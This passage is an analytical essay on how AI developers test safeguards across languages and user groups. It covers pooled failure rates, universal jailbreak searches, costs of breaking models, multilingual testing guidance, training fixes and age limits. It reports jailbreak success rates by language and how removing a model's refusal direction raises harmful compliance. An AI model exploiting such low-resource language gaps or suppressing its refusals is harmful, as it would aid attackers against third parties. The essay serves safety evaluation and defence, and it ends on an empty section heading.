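Leading developers look at different evidence for different harms. For weapons and serious cyberattacks, they assess how much a model could add to an attacker's abilities and whether anyone can find a reliable way past its safeguards. For more common harms, such as advice on drugs or self-harm, they mostly measure how often the model responds safely across many requests. Neither Anthropic's published safeguard tests nor the main industry guidance on multilingual testing sets a maximum attack success rate for the language or user group where safeguards are weakest.

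### Safety results pooled across languages

Anthropic's pooled rate for Fable 5.1 combines results from seven test languages and 16 policy areas. The company also pooled the languages in its single-message results on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating.

A failure rate pooled across languages limits how high the rate in any one tested language can be. On claude.ai, 0.47% of answers gave harmful help. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts and every failure was in one language, that language's failure rate would be 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%. Without the claude.ai system prompt, it could be as high as 37%.

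The limit becomes much looser for smaller groups. Seven languages and 16 policy areas make 112 combinations. If these were equal in size, the model could fail 53% of the time in one of them without changing the claude.ai average. The average also does not cover other languages, such as Swahili or Lao.

Anthropic separates some kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of single messages that the model answered harmlessly, and the percentage of longer conversations in which it behaved appropriately throughout. The API is the interface other companies use to build the model into their own products.

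| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating, single message | 95.69 | 99.43 |
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 99.30 | 100 |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversation | 60 (± 14) | 94 (± 7) |
| Child safety, single message | 99.90 | 99.98 |
| Child safety, conversation | 84 (± 6) | 100 |

Anthropic uses different criteria to grade conversations in each area and warns against comparing scores between areas, so the 60% doesn't show that people in crisis are the worst-protected group. Comparing the two columns is safer, and it suggests that people who use the model through another company's app may get weaker protection if that company adds no safety instructions.

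In response to these results, Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt to correct some of Fable 5.1's answers about self-harm, then released the model. Its overall rate of harmless answers through the API was still the lowest of the five models Anthropic compared, 1.7 to 2.4 points below the others. Three weeks later, Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was also slightly lower than its predecessor's, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

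In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed some decline in the newer Fable 5.2's results too, but was not worried, because most of the rates were still very high and the grading criteria may often have been wrong. A fixed rule against any fall in the average would have blocked the release of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but Anthropic seems to have used its judgment instead.

OpenAI also compares new models with old ones. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. The second result is an improvement for one group of users, but a comparison with an older model cannot show whether that group now has enough protection.

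### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The best-known thresholds that developers publish concern what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards. Anthropic's equivalent policy has a level called CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher level, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

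The capabilities a developer finds in a model can also affect who gets it first. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra was OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, and the company gave it to selected customers before releasing it more widely.

Google DeepMind decided which misuse matters by looking for ways Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, could help attackers enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Expected harm is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability, so this reasoning is closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's. Weak safeguards in Lao would matter only as far as they made a severe attack more likely. Google DeepMind calls its estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

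Outsiders can find it hard to tell what would change a decision. Thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on biological risk and then decides by feel, without explaining what result would have triggered the higher threshold. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a bad result in one language would have changed the decision.

### Why testers look for a universal jailbreak

The average attack success rate is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to release when a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks, of which 999 never work and one works on 90% of requests. The average success rate is 0.09%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can get the model to comply with most requests.

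Testers also care what share of requests an attack works on, because a complicated project needs many answers. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, has one try at each, and succeeds or fails independently each time. With an attack that works on 20% of requests, the attacker would get all ten answers in about one in ten million projects. The chance rises to 5.6% if the attack works on 75% of requests, and to 60% if it works on 95%. Real attackers can retry, but an attack that works on many requests still saves them a lot of work.

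Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by its breadth, how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how much work they need to turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. A critical jailbreak is one that is serious in all four respects, and Anthropic has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1.

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, and in four of them its testers eventually obtained an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. Another outside company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for only two, both dual-use.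 For the harmful questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 3.7%.

These searches aim to find the worst attack, but they can find it only in the languages that testers try. Let $r_g(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ in group $g$, where the groups are languages. Testers who work only in English estimate

$$\max_a\ r_{\text{English}}(a)$$

while an attacker who can choose any language can reach

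$$\max_g\ \max_a\ r_g(a)$$

A jailbreak can work much more often in one language than in another. In tests by Atil and colleagues, one jailbreak worked on GPT-4o 15% of the time in English and 82% of the time in Bengali. If an attack counts as universal when it works on more than 75% of requests, this one was universal in Bengali but not in English. Pooling results across languages can also hide a weakness in one of them. An attack that works 90% of the time in one language and 5% of the time in nine others has a pooled rate of 13.5%.

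A jailbreak that works only in Bengali could be critical under Anthropic's definition of severity, since breadth refers to the number of offensive tasks an attack works on, but someone has to test in Bengali to find it. Anthropic describes the effort and results of the outside tests without separating them by language. OpenAI warned in a revision to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Similarly, finding no jailbreaks in a few languages does not establish that a model is robust in others.

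A search for universal jailbreaks is also a poor test of how well a model protects vulnerable users. One dangerous answer may be enough to harm someone in a crisis. An attack that works on one self-harm request in five could therefore hurt many people, though it is far from universal.

### The cost of breaking a model

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured robustness by estimating how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal attack, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In July 2026 it reported on four models that it had tested with the same attacks, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and related threats.

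Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and developing one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would probably cost more than $14,000.

The comparison is useful because developers usually test their own models in their own ways. But the prices depend on FAR.AI's tools and on the attacker making little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A well-organized criminal group could also easily afford $14,000.

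FAR.AI compares the cost of finding a universal jailbreak across models and risk domains. Its announcement gives no costs by language, though the method could easily be extended to compare languages. If a universal jailbreak cost $14,000 to find in English and $200 in Lao (invented prices), an attacker who could translate would pay about $200. The lowest cost in any language is therefore the one that matters for harm to third parties.

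FAR.AI also points out that an attacker who fails against one model will probably try another, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model available. Attackers can switch models just as they can switch languages, so a well-defended model's weakest language matters less as long as they can break a similarly capable model for $58. If developers fix the weaknesses that are cheaper to exploit, attackers will have more reason to try other languages.

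FAR.AI has also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a minimum set of defenses that other developers already use. Meeting the standard does not guarantee that a model is secure, but a model that falls short is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors can stop. A similar approach could help a committee set a minimum level of robustness for each language. If several developers already keep the attack success rate in Swahili below 5%, for example, it is hard for another to argue that 20% is unavoidable. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems, but for now it is a recommendation.

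### A floor for low-resource languages

The most detailed recommendations on languages come from an industry body for AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and with advanced cyberattacks. It does not set out to cover self-harm or hateful text. Most multilingual safety benchmarks include only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and the Forum suggests that developers could divide languages into three tiers:

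- High-priority languages would get full coverage. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
- Additional languages would get basic coverage.
- Low-resource languages would get a minimum safety floor and targeted research.

Jailbreak tests should also cover languages that few ordinary users write in, because attackers can exploit any language. Otherwise, developers would do the least testing in languages where safeguards may be weakest. The Forum reports that jailbreak safeguards were consistently the weakest in the government institutes' joint exercise, especially outside English.

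The Forum does not give a number for the floor or recommend withholding a model that falls below it. A developer could therefore adopt the tiers and still release a model with a high attack success rate in Lao. To turn the floor into a release rule, the developer would have to choose a maximum attack success rate, the languages to test and the attacks to use.

Testing such a floor would take a lot of work. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes at least 299 attempts, so testing 100 languages would take at least 29,900 for each kind of attack. Software can send the requests, but people have to check the answers, and the Forum wants graders who know both the language and the technical subject. It advises against relying on an automated judge until someone has validated it in that language. The need for secrecy makes this harder, because translators and translation services could leak dangerous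 material, and export controls can restrict who may see it.

The Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script (where relevant), type of harm, attack method and level of grader disagreement, instead of combining them into one score. Anthropic published its cybersecurity test results for Fable 5.1 eight weeks later without separating them by language.

Developers should also test the model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters around it, or both. A developer who tests only the finished product might retrain the model when the filters were the problem.

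Two languages with the same attack success rate may also carry different risks, because the same answer can be more dangerous in one place than another. The Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. It therefore recommends measuring how much a model adds to what people could already do, using a separate baseline of web searches and reference material for each language.

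### Release limits for each type of harm

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, comes closer to a release rule. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, according to the Forum, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft jailbreak test that builds on the benchmark's English prompts. For each type of harm, they calculate

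$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without a jailbreak} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

Goel and colleagues suggest that, before release, an organization define the largest acceptable drop in a model's results under attack for each type of harm. This drop compares the same model with and without an attack, so it is not the gap between groups. Under such a rule, a model with a good average could still fail because of its answers about weapons, for example. The rule therefore works like a worst-group standard, except that the groups are types of harm and each organization chooses its own limit.

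A limit on the drop in a model's safe rate under attack has the same weakness as a limit on the gap between groups, because an unsafe model's rate is already low and has little room to fall. With a limit of 5 points, a model whose safe rate falls from 99% to 89% would fail, while one whose rate falls from 40% to 38% would pass. The draft also grades each model's safety under attack, from poor to excellent, so an organization can require a minimum grade as well.

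Applying the same limit to each language would reveal failures that an English-only test would miss. Under the jailbreak that Atil and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4's safe rate dropped by 41.5 points in Swahili and not at all in English.

The draft was mainly a trial of the method. Goel and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights and did not name them in the results, so a buyer could not use the draft to choose between commercial products.

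### Commitments and legal duties

Unlike a recommendation, which a developer is free to ignore, a commitment gives others something to hold the developer to. The Forum reports that the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognize the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. A developer could fulfill that by funding a new test in Yoruba, whatever its own model scored, so the commitment is much weaker than a promise to withhold a model that fails such a test.

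There is no maximum attack success rate for the weakest language or user group in Anthropic's tests of harmful requests and safeguards for Fable 5.1, FAR.AI's announcement or the Forum's brief. Goel and colleagues propose limits, but these apply to types of harm. A developer may still use a worst-group limit internally, but outsiders could check it only if the developer published both the limit and the results for each group.

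Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework documents how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. Anthropic uses it to comply with rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. As part of the framework, outside evaluators test the company's models, and their findings contribute to launch decisions. This connects safety testing to legal compliance, but it does not establish a legal duty to test each language separately. Anthropic gives no legal reason for its choice of seven languages.

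The wording of the EU AI Act, its code, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 determines whether each requires tests for each group, which a company's system card can't show. A duty to assess catastrophic risk might require tests in several languages if attackers are likely to use them, but it would not necessarily cover dangerous dieting advice given to a teenager. A duty to publish a safety framework would let the developer choose the groups, unless the law specified them.

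A voluntary minimum could become legally binding. If a law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, a developer whose framework sets a minimum defense rate for every language could face penalties for releasing a model that falls below it. That would make the commitment more credible, but it would also give cautious developers a reason to leave the minimum out.

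## Can protection of the weakest group be raised instead?

A developer whose model falls below a floor for one group can try to fix the model instead of withholding it, either by retraining it or by adding checks around it. In the invented example, cutting model X's attack success rate in group C from 30% to 5%, with no change for groups A and B, would give it an average of 2.12% and a worst-group rate of 5%. There would then be no reason to choose model Y. However, both retraining and added checks can also make a model refuse more harmless requests.

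### Giving the worst group more weight in training

Ordinary training lowers the average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained models to lower the error of the worst group instead, with a method called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

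where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are never negative and add up to 1. The highest possible weighted average is the worst group's loss, so the two sides are equal.

The algorithm shifts the weights gradually, which makes training more stable than jumping to whichever group is currently worst. In a simplified version that updates all the groups at once, one step is

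$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of the steps. Suppose groups A, B and C start with equal weights and have losses of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30, the same as model X's attack success rates. With $\eta_q = 1$, their weights after one step are 30.0%, 30.3% and 39.7%. If the losses stayed the same, C's weight would reach nearly 89% after ten steps. In practice the second update lowers C's loss, so its weight grows more slowly. (A single attack either succeeds or fails, so real training uses a smoother loss, such as how unlikely the model is to give the desired answer.)

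With standard settings, group DRO raised the bird model's accuracy in its worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%, but left the hair-color model at 41.1%. Both models already classified nearly every training photograph correctly, so no group had a high training loss for the method to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the models from memorizing the photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% for birds and 86.7% for hair color, and average accuracy was only 0.7 and 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training. A language model could similarly refuse every harmful Lao request in its training data and still fail on new ones.

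Giving small groups more weight in advance is simpler, but it doesn't always work. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, sampling every group equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% from ordinary training and 77.7% from group DRO. Adding Lao examples until there are as many as in English may therefore not improve protection in Lao.

Researchers have since applied the method to other problems. *CTC-DRO* (2025) uses it to reduce differences between languages in speech recognition. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the groups are levels of difficulty. The version closest to safety training is group robust preference optimization, described in *FinRegQA-EU* (2026). Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favor the better one. This version gives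 more weight to groups where the model does that badly, with an adjustment so that small groups are not disadvantaged. *TPO* (2026) also allows for wrong labels on the pairs and for changes in the prompts that each group sends.

A developer can also constrain the differences between groups directly. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The method compares every other group with one reference group, so 40 groups need 39 comparisons instead of 780. But if each group must be within 2 points of the reference, two other groups can be 4 points apart. The guarantee is also looser when the smallest group has few examples. Because the constraint applies to the gap, it could encourage levelling down, although the training also rewards accuracy. On a standard employment dataset,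 the gap in one fairness measure fell from 3.7 points to 0.7 with no loss of accuracy.

### Retraining with one group left out

A fix would take much less work if training on some groups also protected others. Brito and colleagues tested this on the Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Each training pair contained one of the model's own hateful answers, marked as worse, and a refusal from Gemini, marked as better. The researchers left out all of the roughly 2,000 prompts about Native Americans. The model's defense rate on those prompts still rose from 0.32 before retraining to 0.73 after.

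In another run they left out the most effective of their four attack types, and the defense rate against it rose from 0.06 to 0.39. So protection carried over better to a new target than to a new attack, which is a problem because attackers choose the attack. Even for Native Americans, 27% of attacks succeeded.

The result suggests that a model can learn something more general than a list of protected groups. But an automated process wrote the prompts for every group in the same way, so the test prompts closely resembled the training ones. Brito and colleagues also did not check for over-refusal. Every preferred answer was a refusal and MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so the model may simply have learned to refuse more of everything. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the retraining damaged the model's other abilities.

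### Safety training in 44 languages

Few researchers have run safety-training experiments in many languages, as *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The largest such experiment here, in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measures over-refusal. For this experiment, researchers at ETH Zurich replaced the harmful words in English prompts with blanks, translated the rest into 44 languages and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. Many harmful prompts therefore have a harmless counterpart with almost the same wording.

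The researchers trained four small open models on a mix of these prompts and general instructions, then gave the models preference training. The table shows the results before and after both stages. The first two measures are averaged over languages and use prompts wrapped in a jailbreak, and the third is the score on a school mathematics test.

| | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics |
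|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 31.8% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 8.5% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 24.6% → 0.3% | 8.7% → 11.6% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% → 0.5% | 8.2% → 10.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 22.3% → 1.0% | 10.0% → 21.3% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

The attacks almost stopped working. But the training data also contained jailbreaks, so the models may do worse against unfamiliar kinds. All four models lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics, possibly because of the quality of the general instructions, so a developer with better data might see a smaller drop.

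The training made Olmo more likely to refuse harmless prompts from the people it was meant to protect. On requests without a jailbreak, Olmo's average attack success rate over 60 languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. In English, those refusals hardly changed (10.3% before and 10.1% after). Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose much less, from 4.5% to 5.3%, while its attack success rate fell from 15.9% to 2.0%.

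Preference training substantially reduced over-refusal. After the first stage alone, Llama refused 14.1% of the harmless prompts and Olmo 28.4%. For the first Apertus model, about nine in ten preference pairs came from harmless prompts, because the model had almost stopped complying with harmful ones and left little to correct there. Safety training that consists only of refusals, as in Brito and colleagues' experiment, has no step that corrects over-refusal.

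The over-refusal figures may be too high. When fluent speakers with safety expertise checked a sample, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Many of the extra refusals after the first stage were also partial or hedged answers.

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the training data, and attack success fell almost as much in those languages as in the other 44. A developer may therefore not need training data in every language, but still has to test every language, because the average over 60 could be good even if the result in one is bad.

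### Why refusal still fails in Yoruba

Protection may carry over between languages because a model uses much the same internal signal to refuse in all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted:

$$r = \text{average activations (harmful)} - \text{average activations (harmless)}$$

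The result, $r$, is a direction in activation space. Adding it to the model's activations makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely. A direction calculated from English, German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked in nearly all of the 14 languages tested. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests to close to 90% or higher in most cases.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any change to the activations, the three small models from 2024 complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with under 10% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. So the model can refuse in Yoruba, but harmful requests in that language usually don't trigger the refusal.

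Wang and colleagues think the models don't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones clearly enough outside English. They scored how well the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters, and Llama 3.1 8B got 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. It complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba but under 4% in German, where its score was lower, so poor separation on this score can't be the whole explanation.

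Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer a different one in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested the same three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Yoruba, Amharic and Khmer. They then scored each prompt by how far the model's activations pointed in the harmful direction they had calculated from high-resource languages.

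The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of prompt. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the models usually failed to refuse. But in low-resource languages harmful prompts scored lower, often below the range where the models refuse.

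As an invented example, suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, while in Yoruba they score about 4 and 0. The model separates harmful from harmless prompts in both languages but refuses the harmful ones only in English. Lowering the threshold to 2 for Yoruba would fix the problem without retraining.

Aziz and colleagues built a fix along these lines, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to calibrate a small classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless from the model's activations. The system strengthens the harmful direction when the label is harmful and removes it when the label is harmless. They measured success as the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. In the six low-resource languages, this difference was about 34 points without the fix and 54.5 with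 it. An earlier method given the same examples reached 33.6, about the same as with no fix.

A difference of 54.5 percentage points could mean that the model refuses 60% of harmful prompts and 5.5% of harmless ones, or 90% and 35.5%, and users would notice whether it refused 5.5% or 35.5% of their harmless prompts. The tests also used plain requests, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak that fooled the classifier could be especially effective, because the system would then weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

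The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the scores separate the prompts well, a developer can adjust a threshold, but if they barely separate them, the model needs to learn more about the language. Aziz and colleagues found both problems, in proportions that varied between models, and the model still answered some prompts after they strengthened the direction. Refusal may also involve more than one direction, since *Minionese* cites later work that found several dimensions. *Minionese* also reports that fine-tuning on harmless text in a low-resource language can break a model's safeguards, so a developer who improves a model's Yoruba should repeat the safety tests.

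### Filters and self-checks

A filter outside the model can be replaced without retraining the model, but it also has to understand the language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in 11 languages: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. Each system had to distinguish hateful statements without slurs or profanity from harmless text that resembles hate, such as a reply condemning an insult.

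The keyword list and the toxicity classifier did little better than guessing. The guard models did better. In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large version and PolyGuard, another large model. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanized Hindi (Hindi written in the Latin alphabet) it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers could tell the texts apart, with a balanced accuracy (comparable to AUC) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanized Hindi.

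The table gives the percentage of harmless text that each guard model flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful text it missed.

| | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Spanish | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Arabic | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Romanized Hindi | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

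The larger Qwen3Guard flagged less harmless text and missed less hate than the smaller one in English and Spanish. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, it also flagged less harmless text but missed even more hate. The gap in missed hate between English and romanized Hindi was 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 expected by chance. PolyGuard's training covered Arabic and Hindi, yet it flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate there than in any other language except romanized Hindi.

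These models screen requests to chatbots, so hateful statements are outside their usual task, and the harmless text was deliberately difficult. The error rates would be much lower in ordinary use, and the test is weak evidence about jailbreaks. But it shows that a developer can't assume a better filter will help the language that filters serve worst.

Asking a model to check its own answer takes even fewer resources. Atil and colleagues tried this against the jailbreak that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in 47.5% of Swahili requests. With the check, the jailbreak's success rate on Sonnet 4 was at most 0.5% in all ten languages. GPT-4o's rate fell to 3.5% or less in nine languages but only from 82% to 25% in Bengali, so its worst group remained much less protected than the others. Llama 3.1 8B still failed between 46% and 93% of the time. For Qwen2.5 7B, the check raised the rate of unsafe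 answers to plain English requests from 11.5% to 27.5%.

The Sonnet 4 result is impressive for such a simple fix. But the jailbreak's designers had not built it to evade the check, and attackers would adapt. All the requests were harmful, so the rate of over-refusal is again unknown.

### The price of a stricter filter

A developer can make any filter with a threshold block more attacks by lowering the threshold, but the filter will then also block more harmless requests. In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 requests in a language are harmful. A filter that blocks 80% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones lets through 20 attacks and blocks 1,998 harmless requests. If a stricter setting raises those rates to 95% and 10%, the filter lets through 5 attacks and blocks 9,990 harmless requests.

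The stricter setting meets a floor of 90% defense, but it blocks about 530 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. That may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent a rude poem. Only speakers of that language have their harmless requests blocked, even when the attacks would have hurt people elsewhere.

Developers should report both errors for every group, missed harmful text and flagged harmless text, and set a maximum over-refusal rate alongside the minimum defense rate. Reporting only one error can be badly misleading. For example, all three guard models flag harmless text least often in romanized Hindi, but they also miss hate most often in that language. Developers should also report the AUC, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless text, because better separation can reduce both errors, while changing the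 threshold only trades one for the other.

### When to wait for a fix

A developer with a fix in progress can delay the release for everyone or release the model with the affected group excluded. Let $b$ be the benefit per day of releasing to everyone, $p$ the group's share of that benefit and $T$ the number of days the fix will take. Restriction has a one-off cost $F$, which includes building it and wrongly shutting people out, and a daily cost $h$ from harm that continues because people get around it. Delay is better when

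$$T\,\big[(1-p)\,b - h\big] < F$$

With the invented values $p$ = 1%, $b$ = 100, $h$ = 9 and $F$ = 900, delay is better if the fix takes less than 10 days. If the restriction leaks so much that $h$ exceeds 99, delay is better however long the fix takes. Delay also has the advantage when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can enforce a restriction on copies that people run themselves.

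The formula assumes that the fix takes equally long whether or not the developer delays the release. But a developer that has already released the model to 99% of its market may feel little pressure to finish the fix, which is a reason to delay the whole release. A developer that expects a fix within days may also be too optimistic, so it should set a date for reconsidering.

Self-checks and recalibrated thresholds are quick to build but will often take longer to test. Retraining can also be quick. One Apertus run covered up to 1.9 billion tokens (pieces of words) on 128 processors, which should take hours, although preparing the data takes longer. After any of these fixes, the developer has to repeat the tests for every group, including tests with harmless requests. That can take hundreds of attempts per language for each kind of attack, and speakers of each language have to check a sample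 of the answers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for less than three weeks, including the time to build and test a new filter.

Before promising a date, a developer can score a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts in the affected language. If the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well, recalibration will probably help and a short delay is reasonable. If the scores barely separate the two, as with the guard models in Arabic and romanized Hindi, the developer needs new data from people who speak the language and can't know how long the fix will take.

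## When should a model be limited for one population?

Instead of delaying a release until a fix is ready, a developer can limit the model for the group that the safeguards protect worst. It can exclude that group, switch off some features for it, or give it a more cautious version. Companies already limit models by age, profession, country and language, but mostly for reasons other than a measured difference in jailbreak robustness.

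### Limits for minors

Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, adopted one of the strictest age limits. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with the characters for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. Minors could still make short videos and stories with the characters.

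Metz's *Character.AI Chat Ban* links the decision to pressure from lawmakers and to lawsuits in which parents blamed extensive chatbot use for isolation and suicides. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, said the industry does not know whether long, open-ended chats are good or bad. The company was therefore responding to legal pressure and to uncertainty about ordinary use. Nobody had shown that jailbreaks worked better for teenagers.

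There is little evidence of what the ban achieved. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the app's enforcement as weak because a teenager can sign up with a false age. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, more than 2.1 million of the app's 21 million US accounts still belonged to registered minors a year after the ban. Some of those accounts may be dormant, and others may be used only for features that remain open to minors.

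OpenAI chose a milder limit. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) recounts that in September 2025, weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over their son's suicide, OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the system it introduced in January 2026, which estimates whether an account holder is under 18 from how old the account is, when it is active, how it is used and what age the user has stated. Since August 18, 2026, accounts of known or suspected teenagers get ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings.

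OpenAI's stated reason is that teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control and susceptibility to peers. The same answer can therefore do them more harm. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to tell the ages apart, because it was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which it later postponed.

The main evidence on the teen settings comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers sent the same prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the August launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table gives the percentage of answers to those prompts that included each kind of help.

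| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| Hotline, named type of professional or general medical resource | 77 | 74 |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88 | 78 |

With 201 prompts, a drop of three points could easily be chance, but a drop of ten is less likely to be. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. Teenagers' accounts already had some extra protection before August, so the comparison shows only what the new settings added. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play in both rounds, so those refusals can't be attributed to the new settings.

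On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT treats young users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the complaints accuse OpenAI of doing too little to restrict children's access. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that some of the incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, but the states argue that new safeguards do not prove the product safe enough. Suits like these give companies a reason to restrict minors' use whether or not the restriction reduces harm.

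### Vetted access, nationality and language

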